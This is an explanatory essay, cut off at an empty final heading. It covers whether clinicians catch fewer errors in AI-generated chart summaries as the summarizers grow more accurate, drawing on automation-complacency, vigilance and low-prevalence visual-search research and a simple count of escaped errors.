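# Automation complacency and the review of AI clinical summaries as they become more accurate

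## Chart summaries, the clinicians who check them, and how missed errors are counted

An AI chart summary is a short text in which a large language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, condenses a patient's existing medical records. In hospitals, the record system shows a few lines on the patient's history when a clinician opens the chart before a visit. When a patient leaves hospital, the software drafts part of the discharge summary, which the next doctor reads to learn what happened during the stay.

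Hospitals that use AI chart summaries count on clinicians to catch the software's mistakes. Research on automation in other fields suggests that people check a machine less well when it is usually right. A more accurate summarizer makes fewer mistakes, but clinicians may catch a smaller share of them, and the number that reach patients depends on both.

Hospitals want the summaries because charts have become very long. Kahl, Frieden and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, cite research that outpatient notes grew 60% longer in a decade and that clinicians spend more than five minutes on a single chart. They tested a summarizer that Epic, a large electronic health record vendor, built into its software. Physicians at UC San Diego Health picked notes from a list, and the tool sent those notes to GPT-4 with the same fixed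 instruction for every department. The tool could handle so little text at a time that one physician got a summary of only two notes.

Newer tools draw on more of the record. *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search* (Yeh, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Scout, a tool built by Duke University's health system. Scout searches notes, laboratory results, medications and imaging reports, and attaches a citation to each claim in its answer. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026), from Stanford, concerns AI drafts of the "brief hospital course", the narrative part of a discharge summary.

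An ambient scribe drafts a clinical note from a recording of the consultation, so the clinician who reviews the draft can compare it with a conversation they had minutes ago. A chart summary instead draws on notes that other people wrote, sometimes years earlier, and its reader may never have seen them. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice*, a narrative review, rates the evidence of benefit to patients as weaker for chart summaries than for ambient documentation.

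The clinician is responsible for the text even when AI drafts it. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on AI scribes, finds that regulators come closest to agreeing on this point. Manitoba's medical regulator, for example, requires doctors to "verify and validate" AI content before it enters the patient record. Kahl and colleagues likewise hold the physician responsible for verifying a chart summary and liable for acting on a wrong one.

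Clinicians sign discharge summaries, which marks a moment of review, but a summary that appears before a visit may never enter the record. In *Artificial intelligence-generated encounter summaries*, Silberlust, Solanki and colleagues (2025) report that when NYU Langone Health in New York gave Epic's tool to 22 clinicians, only 18% put its text into their own notes. For the rest, the only check was whatever they did before acting on the summary.

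### Why a full check means rereading the chart

Errors in a summary come in two kinds. A fabrication, or hallucination, is a statement that the source does not support. An omission is a relevant fact in the source that the summary leaves out.

A reader can find a fabrication by checking the summary against the source note. In one case at UC San Diego, a cardiology note recorded severe narrowing of the aortic valve, but the summary listed it as moderate. Software can make this check quicker with citations, as Scout does, or with the click-to-inspect links that *Sentence-Level Provenance for AI Medical Record Summarization in a Click-to-Inspect Interface* tested with clinicians.

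A checker can't find an omission by clicking on a sentence in the summary. Another physician at UC San Diego noticed that a summary had left out a patient's assessment for a kidney transplant, although one of the source notes listed it. Lin and colleagues point out that a checker looking for such gaps must go through the chart, decide which facts matter and then see whether the summary covers them. The checker does the work the summary was meant to save and also has to read the summary.

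Omissions also seem to be the more common problem. In comments on 147 summaries, Kahl and colleagues counted 46 complaints of missing information and 5 of hallucinated or erroneous content. The comments came from ten physicians, and nobody checked the summaries against the charts, so the count leaves out any omissions the physicians overlooked.

An AI summary may leave out a reason rather than a fact. *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation*, a study of clinicians' accounts, describes a rehabilitation doctor who received an AI-written discharge summary from another hospital. It listed the drugs the hospital had started but left out why the team chose an unusual mix of painkillers and whether the patient, who was on an anticonvulsant, had ever had a seizure. The doctor had to notice the gap and then recover the reasoning from the source records.

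Clinicians do not have time to do this for every patient. At NYU Langone, average review time per visit fell from 3 minutes 22 seconds to 3 minutes 4 seconds after the summaries were introduced, which was not a statistically significant change. But five of the 22 clinicians (22.7%) said they sometimes skipped the full notes because of the summary. Kahl and colleagues advise physicians who are short of time to treat a summary as a starting point and not as a replacement for chart review, but these physicians are the least able to go on to the chart.

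### Bainbridge's ironies

Doubts about this division of labor are more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about industrial plants that ran under automatic control while a human operator stood by. She argued that designers who think operators are unreliable try to remove them from the system, yet still leave them the tasks that the designers can't work out how to automate, so the operators end up with a job that nobody designed.

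That job is to watch the automatic system and take over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without practice. Bainbridge suspected that the plants of her day relied on the experience of people who had once run them by hand, and that later generations of operators would not have it.

Bainbridge also considered monitoring difficult, citing Mackworth's vigilance experiments, published in 1950, which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can replace constant watching, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails, and operators do not monitor a system well after it has worked acceptably for a long time. Managers sometimes make operators keep a written log to hold their attention, but Bainbridge remarked that people can write down numbers without noticing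 what they are.

Bainbridge's most serious objection applies even to an operator who never tires. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than the operator, weighing more factors at greater speed. The operator therefore cannot follow its decisions step by step, and can judge only whether the results look acceptable. If the company installed it because human judgment was not good enough, nobody can say whose decision should stand when the two differ. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task". She added that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

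Some of this fits a hospital less well. The half-hour limit applies to a continuous watch, while a clinician reads a summary in a minute or two between other duties. Unlike a chemical process, which keeps changing while the operator thinks, a chart stays the same, so a clinician with enough time could check every line.

The judgment of acceptability works almost the same way for chart summaries. A clinician who has not read the notes can judge only whether the summary is plausible, and a summary that omits the transplant assessment is still plausible. The log's counterpart is the signature, which shows that a clinician approved the text but not that she compared it with the notes. Bainbridge argued that people monitor reliable machines badly, but she gave no figure for how much worse they do it as the machine improves.

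### Four ways to miss an error

Psychologists now distinguish several effects that writers on clinical AI tend to run together.

- Vigilance decrement is the fall in detection of rare signals as time on watch lengthens. It is the effect behind Bainbridge's half hour.
- Automation complacency is poor monitoring of an automated system that is usually right. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) places it in situations where other tasks compete for the operator's attention, which describes most clinics.
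- Automation bias is following a machine's wrong output, or failing to act because the machine gave no warning. One NYU Langone summary stated that a patient was not taking a blood thinner when in fact the patient was. A doctor who prescribed on the strength of it would show automation bias.
- The prevalence effect is the rise in the miss rate when the thing searched for is rare. It can occur with no machine involved, when a person searches image after image for something that is hardly ever there.

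These effects have different causes, which are hours on watch, the machine's good record, the machine's wrong advice, and the rarity of the target. AHRQ, the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes the clinician as the "final filter" for AI output and warns that people grow less watchful when a model rarely errs. AHRQ calls this vigilance decrement. By the definitions above it is complacency, because it depends on the model's record rather than on hours on watch, and a clinician can show it on the first summary of the morning.

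As a summarizer becomes more accurate, clinicians have more reason to trust it and its errors become rarer, so complacency and the prevalence effect can both grow. Longer shifts are a separate issue, as is alert fatigue, in which a machine interrupts too often and people ignore its warnings because most earlier ones were unimportant or false.

### Counting escaped errors

Whatever the cause of a miss, its importance for patients depends on a count. Let N be the number of summaries. The error rate p is the share of them that contain an error before anyone reviews them. The miss rate m is the share of those errors that the reviewer does not catch, so the detection rate is 1 − m. An escaped error is one that is still there after review:

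escaped errors = N × p × m

Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, and Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, use the same product in their papers on checking AI output in general. It assumes that each faulty summary contains one error. If summaries often contain several, p has to be the number of errors per summary.

Suppose a hospital produces 1,000 summaries a month and replaces its summarizer with a better one. The table shows the original tool and three possible outcomes.

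| Summarizer and reviewers | Errors before review | Miss rate | Caught | Escaped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original tool | 100 | 30% | 70 | 30 |
| Half the errors, reviewers as good as before | 50 | 30% | 35 | 15 |
| Half the errors, reviewers much worse | 50 | 70% | 15 | 35 |
| A fifth of the errors, reviewers much worse | 20 | 70% | 6 | 14 |

The claim that clinicians "catch less" when AI improves may mean any of three things. It may mean that they catch fewer errors, which is true of every new tool in the table, including the one whose reviewers are as good as before. It may mean that they catch a smaller share of errors, which is true wherever the miss rate has risen from 30% to 70%. Or it may mean that more errors go undetected, which happens in the table only with 50 errors and a 70% miss rate. An experiment showing that the detection rate falls as errors become rarer supports the claim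 about shares but does not settle whether more errors go undetected.

The condition for that is easy to derive. Write p₁ and m₁ for the old error and miss rates, p₂ and m₂ for the new ones. With N unchanged, escapes rise if p₂ × m₂ is greater than p₁ × m₁, which rearranges to

m₂ / m₁ > p₁ / p₂

More accurate summaries leave patients worse off only if the miss rate grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks. If errors halve, a miss rate that starts at 30% must rise above 60%, so patients would be worse off at 70%. If errors fall to a fifth, the miss rate would have to exceed 150%, which is impossible.

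Missed errors cannot rise once the new error rate is below p₁ × m₁, the old error rate times the old miss rate, because reviewers can't miss more than 100% of errors. In the example, this threshold is 10% × 30%, or 3%. Below 3%, fewer than 30 errors per 1,000 summaries get through even if nobody reads the summaries. The risk therefore lies in moderate improvements, here those that leave the error rate between 3% and 10%. It is also greatest where review used to work well. If the original reviewers had missed 60% of errors, the threshold would be 6%, because they were catching fewer errors to begin with.

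A hospital cannot easily tell which row of the table applies to it because, as Naito notes, institutions observe only the errors that reviewers detect. A hospital sees 15 corrections a month if reviewers miss 70% of 50 errors, leaving 35 uncorrected. It sees about the same number if they miss 30% of 21 errors, leaving about 6. Either way, corrections have dropped from 70 to 15, and the new tool looks like a success. Finding the miss rate requires knowing how many errors there were, so experimenters use planted errors, which are known mistakes they put into an output on purpose.

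The error rate is also hard to measure. In *One note in three* (2026), a census of three AI scribes, the share of notes flagged rose from 28% to 97% when only the review standard changed. Comparing old and new tools means little unless reviewers apply the same standard to both.

The miss rate can also rise when reviewers are as careful as before, because if a new model stops making the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones are harder to spot and reviewers will miss a larger share of them. Reviewers may also have sensible reasons to spend less time on checks that seldom find anything, a choice that Lijo models. The count also weights every error equally, so a wrong date for an old endoscopy, which NYU Langone's clinicians also reported, adds as much to the total as the missing blood thinner.

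### What a larger volume does

So far N has stayed the same, but in practice people use a tool more when it works well. Yeh and colleagues report that monthly tasks on Scout rose about tenfold between February and July 2026, the month Duke opened it to more than 8,000 eligible accounts. Only some of those tasks were summaries, but the increase shows how quickly N can grow.

Take the 1,000 summaries again, with the error rate halved to 5% and reviewers who still miss 30%. Escapes fall from 30 to 15. If the hospital now produces 2,000 summaries a month, they are back at 30, and the gain in accuracy has gone without any reviewer becoming less careful. At 10,000 summaries there are 150. Volume enters the break-even rule as one more factor: escapes rise when

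(N₂ / N₁) × (m₂ / m₁) > p₁ / p₂

The safe point falls as the number of summaries grows. In the example, it drops from 3% to 1.5% when the number doubles and to 0.3% when the number increases tenfold.

More summaries can also raise the miss rate itself. Naito argues that when outputs need more review time than reviewers have, some go unreviewed or get a less thorough check, and detection falls. His paper is theoretical and mainly covers fields such as patent examination, where anyone may submit work. He excludes AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff, because the caseload sets the number of outputs there.

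Chart summaries do not fit that exception neatly. A clinician can request several for one patient, and the 80,465 Scout tasks that Yeh and colleagues analyzed covered 37,002 patient records. In one week of June 2026, the number of tasks grew by 54.9%, while the number of active users, who had to read the results, grew by 8.8%.

A higher total of escaped errors may not mean more harm. A single patient's risk depends on the rate of escaped errors per summary, which in the example halves from 3% to 1.5% however many summaries the hospital produces. Naito holds that where errors can do severe harm, the absolute number of failures should set the limit. Lijo would compare the work people do with the tool against the same work without it, and count only the additional errors that occur with it. For chart summaries, that requires knowing how often clinicians miss the same facts when they skim a long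 chart unaided or do not open it at all. If they miss those facts more often without the tool than with a reviewed summary, the extra summaries leave patients better off even though they add to the hospital's count of escaped errors.

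## Watching a reliable machine: the flight-simulation experiments

In the early 1990s, psychologists began to measure what Bainbridge had only argued, using volunteers who flew simple simulators on a personal computer. Their method came from older research on people who watched a display without automated help.

### Mackworth's clock test

The Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, to study lapses of attention on long watches. In his clock test, which he described in 1948, participants watched a pointer move round a dial in single steps for two hours and had to report its occasional double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent after the first half hour, then more gradually until the end. Noyes notes in a short history of the test that people also took longer to respond as the watch went on. Mackworth found that shorter watches, rest breaks and feedback improved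 performance, and so did amphetamines for a while.

Feedback is the remedy clinicians most obviously lack, since a doctor who overlooks an error in a chart summary usually hears nothing about it. The rest of Mackworth's result applies poorly to reviewing AI summaries, because his participants did the detecting themselves instead of monitoring a machine that did it for them.

### Constant reliability and high reliability

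In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), 40 participants flew a simulator for four 30-minute sessions. They tracked a target and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions. The routine missed some malfunctions, and the participants had to notice those themselves. Reliability meant the percentage of malfunctions the routine detected, so its error rate was the percentage it missed.

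The automation's reliability stayed constant for some participants, at either a low or a high level, and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes with the automation, participants who had constant reliability detected far fewer of its failures than those for whom reliability kept changing.

The headline result of this experiment compares machines of constant reliability with machines whose reliability varied, and some of the constant machines were poor. It therefore doesn't show that people check a more reliable machine less well, though writers often cite it as evidence of this. Applied to a hospital, the result predicts that clinicians will check any summarizer of constant quality poorly, even one that has been equally mediocre for a year. It does not predict that they will catch a smaller share of errors once the error rate drops from 10% to 5%.

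Other experimenters did vary the level of reliability. May and colleagues, also in 1993, found that people detected more failures when the machine was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the monitoring by hand. Singh, Tiwari and Singh later gave 120 non-pilots either 30 or 60 minutes of training on a flight simulator and compared three reliability conditions over two sessions. A steady, high level of reliability increased complacency. These results support at least the direction of the claim about accuracy.

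### Machines that almost never fail

The automation in the early experiments failed many times in a session, but the equipment that airlines and hospitals buy fails much less often. In 1996 Molloy and Parasuraman therefore tested automation that failed only once in a half-hour session. They varied the timing of the failure and the complexity of the participants' work. People were more likely to miss a failure late in the session than one near the start, and the complexity of their work also affected how well they monitored the automation.

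When the automation fails only once, the miss rate becomes the share of participants who missed that failure. A single failure also limits the damage. An operator who catches eight of a routine's ten failures still misses two, but can miss at most one if a better routine fails only once.

Bailey and Scerbo (2007), in *Automation-induced complacency for monitoring highly reliable systems*, came closest to addressing the question about accuracy. In two studies, participants flew by hand while monitoring several simulated aircraft displays for failures. Bailey and Scerbo varied how reliable the system was and how demanding it was to monitor, and tested whether participants would detect a single failure over three sessions. Monitoring got worse as reliability increased, and was severely impaired at the levels Bailey and Scerbo call realistic. It also got worse as participants gained experience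 with the system and when the monitoring task required more thought.

Trust increased with reliability in both studies. *The Effects of Operator Trust, Complacency Potential, and Task Complexity on Monitoring* (Bailey, 2004), the dissertation behind the paper, adds that operators who reported more trust, more confidence and more frequent use of automation monitored worse overall. That fits the idea that trust makes people careless, but the prevalence effect could lower detection even without trust.

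Raising reliability from 98% to 99% halves the number of failures, so people miss more failures in total only if their miss rate more than doubles. Bailey and Scerbo call the impairment severe, but it could be that large or much smaller.

In a more recent experiment, participants detected about the same share of failures whether the automated displays were 70%, 85% or 95% reliable. Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment*, had 96 participants monitor several displays at once. Raising reliability from 70% to 95% cuts the errors per 100 outputs from 30 to 5, so if people miss the same share of errors, only a sixth as many go unnoticed.

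The conflict with Bailey and Scerbo may come from the design of Foroughi's study. Each participant watched good and bad displays side by side, and the bad ones may have kept them suspicious of the rest. Errors were also fairly common, since even the best display was wrong one time in twenty. A clinician usually works with one summarizer for months, which is closer to Bailey and Scerbo's arrangement.

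Foroughi and colleagues also compared automation misses, in which the machine fails to report a real problem, with false alarms, in which it reports a problem that does not exist. Participants overlooked automation misses about 2.5 times as often as false alarms. The nearest counterparts in a chart summary are omissions and fabrications, respectively.

The difference matters because a better model may not reduce both kinds equally. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of fabrications and 50% of omissions, which is the same ratio of 2.5. If a tool makes 50 of each, reviewers miss 10 fabrications and 25 omissions, or 35% of all errors. If an improved tool makes 10 fabrications and still makes 50 omissions, they miss 2 fabrications and 25 omissions, or 45% of all errors. The miss rate has risen by ten points even though the reviewers work exactly as before and the number of missed errors has fallen from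 35 to 27.

*Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection in Automated Decision Aids* reanalyzes data on 60 people from a 2026 experiment by Tan and colleagues. Participants used a decision aid that started at either 75% or 90% reliability, and in some conditions it then lost 5% or 10% of that reliability without warning. People were more likely to report a problem when the loss was larger and when they had seen more trials. When the loss was small, they reported it less often if the aid had started at 90%.

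That result is surprising because the drop in the better aid's accuracy should have been easier to notice. A drop from 90% to 85% increases errors by half, while a drop from 75% to 70% increases them by only a fifth. A hospital could face the same problem if a software update made a good summarizer slightly worse, because the clinicians who had found it most reliable might be the last to complain.

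### What competing tasks do

In Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh's experiments, participants detected failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, and variations in the automation's reliability made no difference. Detection was poor only when they also had to track a target and manage fuel. Foroughi and colleagues likewise found worse detection under high workload. The natural explanation is that people shift their attention from the machine to the tasks that aren't automated.

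One experiment does not fit well with the idea that people prone to complacency simply move their attention from the automated task to the manual ones. MITRE (2021), a US research organization, describes it in a review of work on complacency. Forty students monitored an automated system while they managed fuel and tracked a target by hand, in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. Students prone to complacency did worse at both monitoring and tracking. If they had only shifted their attention, their tracking should have been better.

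The questionnaires suggest that some people may also miss automation failures because they are generally inattentive, rather than because they trust the machine. The students' complacency scores had a correlation of 0.60 with their scores for proneness to boredom and 0.71 with their scores for everyday mental slips, such as forgetting why one entered a room. Correlations that high suggest that the complacency scale partly measures general inattentiveness, which would harm performance on any task. The evidence is thin, though, because there were only 40 students.

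The single-task result suggests that hospitals might improve review more by protecting time for it than by reminding clinicians to be careful. Detection suffered when people had other tasks to do, as a clinician does when she reads summaries between patients while messages arrive. Sitting down only to check summaries is closer to the single-task condition, where detection did not suffer, although if she does it for hours she may face the decline in detection that Mackworth found.

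### Automation that does more of the job

Automation researchers study a machine's reliability, which is how often it is right, and its degree of automation, which is how much of the job it takes over. They divide a job into four stages: gathering information, analyzing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A machine has a higher degree of automation if it covers later stages or does more within a stage.

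A meta-analysis of 18 experiments, published in 2014, compared the effects of different degrees of automation. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the researchers ranked the conditions within each one and calculated rank correlations, where +1 means that performance always rises with the degree of automation and −1 means that it always falls. The average correlation was +0.51 for routine work, −0.34 for work that people had to resume by hand after the automation broke down, and −0.29 for awareness of the situation. The researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall farther.

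The trade-off was steepest in six experiments in which the automation went from analyzing information to choosing an action. The averages were +0.68 for routine work and −0.90 after a breakdown, but the second average comes from only two of the six experiments.

A chart summary is on the safer side of that line because it condenses information and leaves the decision to the clinician. A tool that also proposed the treatment plan would cross it. This should not reassure hospitals much, however, because the automation in these experiments failed openly and people had to take over, whereas a wrong summary looks just like a correct one. The meta-analysis is therefore better evidence of how well clinicians would manage if the summarizer went offline than of how many of its errors they catch.

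It also relies heavily on students, who took part in all but four of the experiments. Jamieson and Skraaning (2019) tested the prediction in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, using expert operators who performed realistic tasks in a full-scale nuclear power plant simulator. They judged the earlier support for the prediction weak for complex work and, as their title indicates, did not find the trade-off.

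Several of the researchers behind the meta-analysis, including Wickens and Onnasch, responded in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. They accept that the degree of automation had no effect in the nuclear simulator but deny that the experiment properly tested their claim. They also concede that the meta-analysis lacked real operators in complex settings. Clinicians are experts who do complex work, so the dispute concerns the studies that most resemble their work.

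### Fault or sensible sampling

Moray and Inagaki objected in 2000 to counting a missed failure as poor monitoring, as this section has done so far. A person with several things to watch has to divide her time among them, and it is rational to look less often at a source that is rarely wrong. Even if she divides her time perfectly, she will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs. To show complacency, an experimenter therefore has to show that the operator looked less often than the best strategy required, not just that she missed a failure.

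Suppose a fault shows on a gauge for ten seconds and then clears. An operator with two other tasks looks at the gauge every 30 seconds, so she catches a third of the faults and misses 67 out of 100 without departing from her routine. If the equipment improves and the number of faults falls from 100 to 25, she has good reason to look less often, say once a minute, and she then catches only a sixth of them. Her miss rate rises from 67% to 83%, but the number of faults she misses falls from 67 to about 21.

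In 2004, Dekker and Hollnagel criticized complacency as a folk model, a familiar word that takes the place of an explanation. An investigator learns that a crew missed a warning, concludes that the crew was complacent, and then gives complacency as the reason for the miss. No evidence could prove such an explanation wrong. Singh and colleagues invite this criticism by defining complacency as the inability to detect an automation malfunction. Under that definition, complacency cannot cause a missed malfunction, because the two are the same thing.

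Parasuraman and Manzey answered both objections in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*. They agreed that a missed failure is not enough to show complacency and pointed to experiments that had also recorded where people looked. In one study, air traffic controllers who missed a conflict between aircraft had looked less at the radar display. Other experimenters listed the information a person would need to verify the machine's advice and recorded how much of it each participant consulted. Such a list provides the standard for adequate checking that Moray and Inagaki had asked for. It also answers Dekker and Hollnagel, because it does not depend on whether the person caught the error.

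Parasuraman and Manzey found complacency in experts as well as novices and reported that simple practice does not remove it. They treat it as a matter of how people distribute attention, which brings them somewhat closer to Moray and Inagaki, since a rational sampler also distributes attention. The two pairs still disagree about whether people distribute it well.

I doubt that the rational account fully explains how clinicians review chart summaries. To sample rationally, an operator needs a fair idea of how often the machine is wrong. Clinicians seldom have one because they, like the hospital, see mostly the errors they catch. Skipping a check also saves the doctor time while the patient bears the risk, so a choice that makes sense for a busy doctor may not make sense for the hospital. Later models of effort account explicitly for this time and risk.

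How a hospital should respond depends on why doctors skip checks. If they skip them because each one takes minutes and rarely finds anything, lecturing them on vigilance will change little, and the hospital should make checks quicker. If they mean to check but forget, or overestimate the tool, reminders and practice with real errors are more likely to help.

### From gauges to charts

Errors are harder to detect in a simulator than in a clinic for two reasons. A simulated fault may be gone when the operator next looks, whereas a clinician can read a summary at her own pace. A doctor who has treated a patient for years can also spot a wrong diagnosis without checking the notes, but a simulator operator has no comparable prior knowledge.

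The clinician is also at a disadvantage because she cannot see an omission by looking only at the summary, whereas a simulator operator who looks at the right gauge at the right time can see that something is wrong. Experiments that recorded which information people consulted before accepting a machine's advice are therefore closer to her situation than those that recorded only whether people noticed a failure.

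The effect of competing tasks transfers most easily to the review of AI summaries, because it does not depend on dials or continuous monitoring. The effect of experience probably transfers too, but the simulator experiments cover hours of use, while a hospital tool stays in service for years. Bailey and Scerbo saw monitoring decline over only three sessions. A hospital that tests its reviewers in the first weeks of a new summarizer may therefore measure the best detection rate it will ever get, and should repeat the test once the tool has become routine.

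## Searching for rare targets: the visual-search experiments

An AI summary stays on the screen until the clinician closes it, and so do the images that radiologists and airport screeners search. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the older vigilance experiments used fleeting signals, so they did not show how people search for rare things in an image that stays visible. Psychologists have since tested this many times. In most of these experiments no machine helps with the search, so misplaced trust in a machine cannot explain the prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss targets more often when they are rare.

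### A simulated baggage search

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) showed volunteers pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage, with semi-transparent photographs of objects overlapping on a noisy background. The volunteers had to report whether one of the objects was a tool. The table shows their miss rates at three levels of prevalence, and what those rates mean for 1,000 pictures.

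| Pictures with a tool | Tools per 1,000 pictures | Miss rate | Tools missed per 1,000 pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

Although the miss rate rose more than fourfold, tools became fifty times rarer, so searchers missed far fewer of them. By the break-even rule, the miss rate would have had to rise more than fiftyfold for total misses to increase, which is impossible from a starting point of 7%. Writers on AI oversight nevertheless cite such results as a warning.

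Few hospitals will find a summarizer that makes fifty times fewer errors than their last one. The drop in tool frequency from 10% to 1% is closer to their situation, and it made the miss rate 1.9 times as high. If the miss rate grew steadily between the levels tested, it rose by 20% to 45% each time the number of tools halved. It would have to double each time for the number of missed tools to stay the same.

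The gain can still disappear if people search more pictures as targets become rarer. The Boston radio station WBUR (2011) reported an example from a talk by Wolfe. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 weapons hidden among 40 bags, but eight or nine when the same 20 are spread among 1,000 bags. A hospital would be in the same position if its use of a summarizer grew as fast as the error rate fell.

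*The Influence of Error Density on Error Detection Efficiency* (Ahr, 1959) describes a radar experiment by Deese and Ormond in which rarer signals led to more misses, even without extra volume. People watched a simulated radar screen for three hours. They detected 88% of targets when 40 appeared each hour, 64% when 20 did and 46% when 10 did, so they missed about 4.8, 7.2 and 5.4 targets an hour. Halving the targets from 40 to 20 an hour therefore increased the number missed by half. Watching a live screen for hours is more like Mackworth's clock test than like reading a summary, but the experiment shows that the break-even point can be crossed in practice.

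Data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items are harder to interpret. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players spotted items that appeared more than 1% of the time in 92% of cases, but spotted the 30 items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time in only 27%. These ranges don't show whether players miss more of a common item or a rare one in total. If the frequencies were exactly 1% and 0.15%, 100,000 bags would contain 1,000 of a common item, of which players would miss 80, and 150 of a rare one, of which they would miss about 110. At 2% and 0.1%, they would miss 160 and 73. The common and rare items are also different objects, and some may be harder to recognize.

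The game suggests that searchers respond to how rare each kind of target is, not only to how rare targets are overall. Omissions as a group may be common in chart summaries, while most clinicians never see a summary that omits a kidney-transplant assessment.

### Saying yes, and giving up

Psychologists explain the effect with signal detection theory, which describes decisions made on uncertain evidence. Suppose a screener gives each bag a score for how suspicious it looks. Harmless bags score 0 on average and bags with a weapon score 2. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, so some harmless bags score higher than some bags with weapons. The screener opens every bag that scores above a threshold called her criterion. Her sensitivity, or how well she can tell the two kinds of bag apart, is the distance between the two averages, here 2.

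With a criterion of 1, she misses 16% of the weapons and opens 16% of the harmless bags. If she raises it to 1.5, she misses 31% of the weapons and opens 7% of the harmless bags. Her sensitivity is the same, but she needs more evidence before she opens a bag.

Raising the criterion makes sense when targets are rare, unless missing one would be a disaster. If 10 of 1,000 bags hold weapons, the screener with the higher criterion misses one or two more weapons on average but searches 91 fewer harmless bags. If 500 of the bags hold weapons, she misses 75 more and searches only 46 fewer harmless bags.

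Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, describe a model in which people also adjust a second threshold, the quitting threshold, which governs how long they search before deciding that nothing is there. When targets are rare, people give up sooner and may never look at a tool in a corner of the picture.

The evidence for the shift in criterion is strong. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that people's criterion moved toward "no target" by about 1.8 standard deviations when targets were rare. Sensitivity did not reliably change. The size of the shift is less certain than its direction, because small studies reported the largest shifts and fewer than half of some 140 eligible comparisons had usable data. Early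 quitting probably explains only part of the effect, since several attempts to slow searchers down did little to reduce their misses.

Both thresholds also apply to reviewing chart summaries. A clinician's criterion is how odd a statement must look before she opens the source note, and a false alarm occurs when she opens the note and finds the statement correct. If most of her checks are false alarms, she will want a stronger reason to check again, and she will miss fabrications that look only slightly odd. Her quitting threshold matters more for omissions, because she must decide how far back to read in the notes before concluding that the summary left nothing out.

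### Hasty answers

In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff proposed that many of the misses were slips of the hand. A person who has answered "no" to dozens of pictures in a row may press the "no" key again just as she notices the tool. To test this, they asked 20 young adults to look for tools among toys, clothing, birds and other objects, and let half of the participants press a key to reverse their previous answer.

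The participants without that key missed 10% of tools at 50% prevalence, 19% at 10% and 31% at 2%, much as in the 2005 experiment. Those who could correct themselves missed 4%, 10% and 10%, and the differences were not statistically significant. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that prevalence does not affect errors in a search that people can correct. Ten people per group is a small sample for that conclusion, especially as the miss rate among those who could correct themselves still more than doubled when prevalence fell from 50% to 10% or 2%.

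Van Wert and colleagues, including Wolfe, replied in 2009 with three experiments on realistic X-ray images of luggage. The prevalence effect remained even when participants could correct their answers. Other researchers later found the same with dashboard videos of road hazards. In a cluttered image, people may fail to see the target, so a chance to correct their answers would not help.

Fleck and Mitroff themselves doubted that haste explained errors in medicine. Their participants answered in under three seconds on average, whereas a radiologist spends 30 to 90 seconds on a scan. They also cited a 2003 laboratory study by Gur and colleagues that found no significant effect of prevalence on how accurately readers detected disease. A clinician who spends a minute or two on a summary works at about a radiologist's pace, so by their reasoning the rarity of errors might not make her more likely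 to miss them.

### Cancers hidden in a screening clinic

In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) tested this on radiologists at work. Over nine months they slipped 100 old mammograms, 50 of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 breast radiologists at an academic hospital. The extra cases raised the share of mammograms with cancer from about 0.3% to about 1%, and no radiologist reported recognizing any of them as planted. Nine months after that phase ended, six of the radiologists read all 100 cases in a laboratory in about three hours, knowing they were in a study.

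The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the laboratory. All six laboratory readers found the same seven of the 15 cancers missed in the clinic, and at least one reader found each of the other eight, so the signs were visible. The false alarm rate on healthy cases was 20% in the clinic and 27% in the laboratory. A stricter criterion for calling a case abnormal in the clinic would produce this pattern, although the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

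The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that radiologists should have been more motivated in the clinic, where they believed the patients were real, so a difference in motivation would have made the effect they found smaller. Competing tasks are harder to rule out, because working radiologists have other duties, and the flight simulations showed how much other duties can reduce detection. The clinic's miss rate is also based on only 15 missed cancers, each read once by whichever radiologist happened to get the case.

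Even so, this is better evidence about clinicians than any experiment with students and pictures of tools. It also easily passes the break-even test, because the miss rate rose only 2.5 times while prevalence fell fiftyfold. However, the cancers were the same in both settings, so the experiment doesn't account for the possibility that a better summarizer makes fewer errors but ones that are harder to spot.

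### Bursts of common targets

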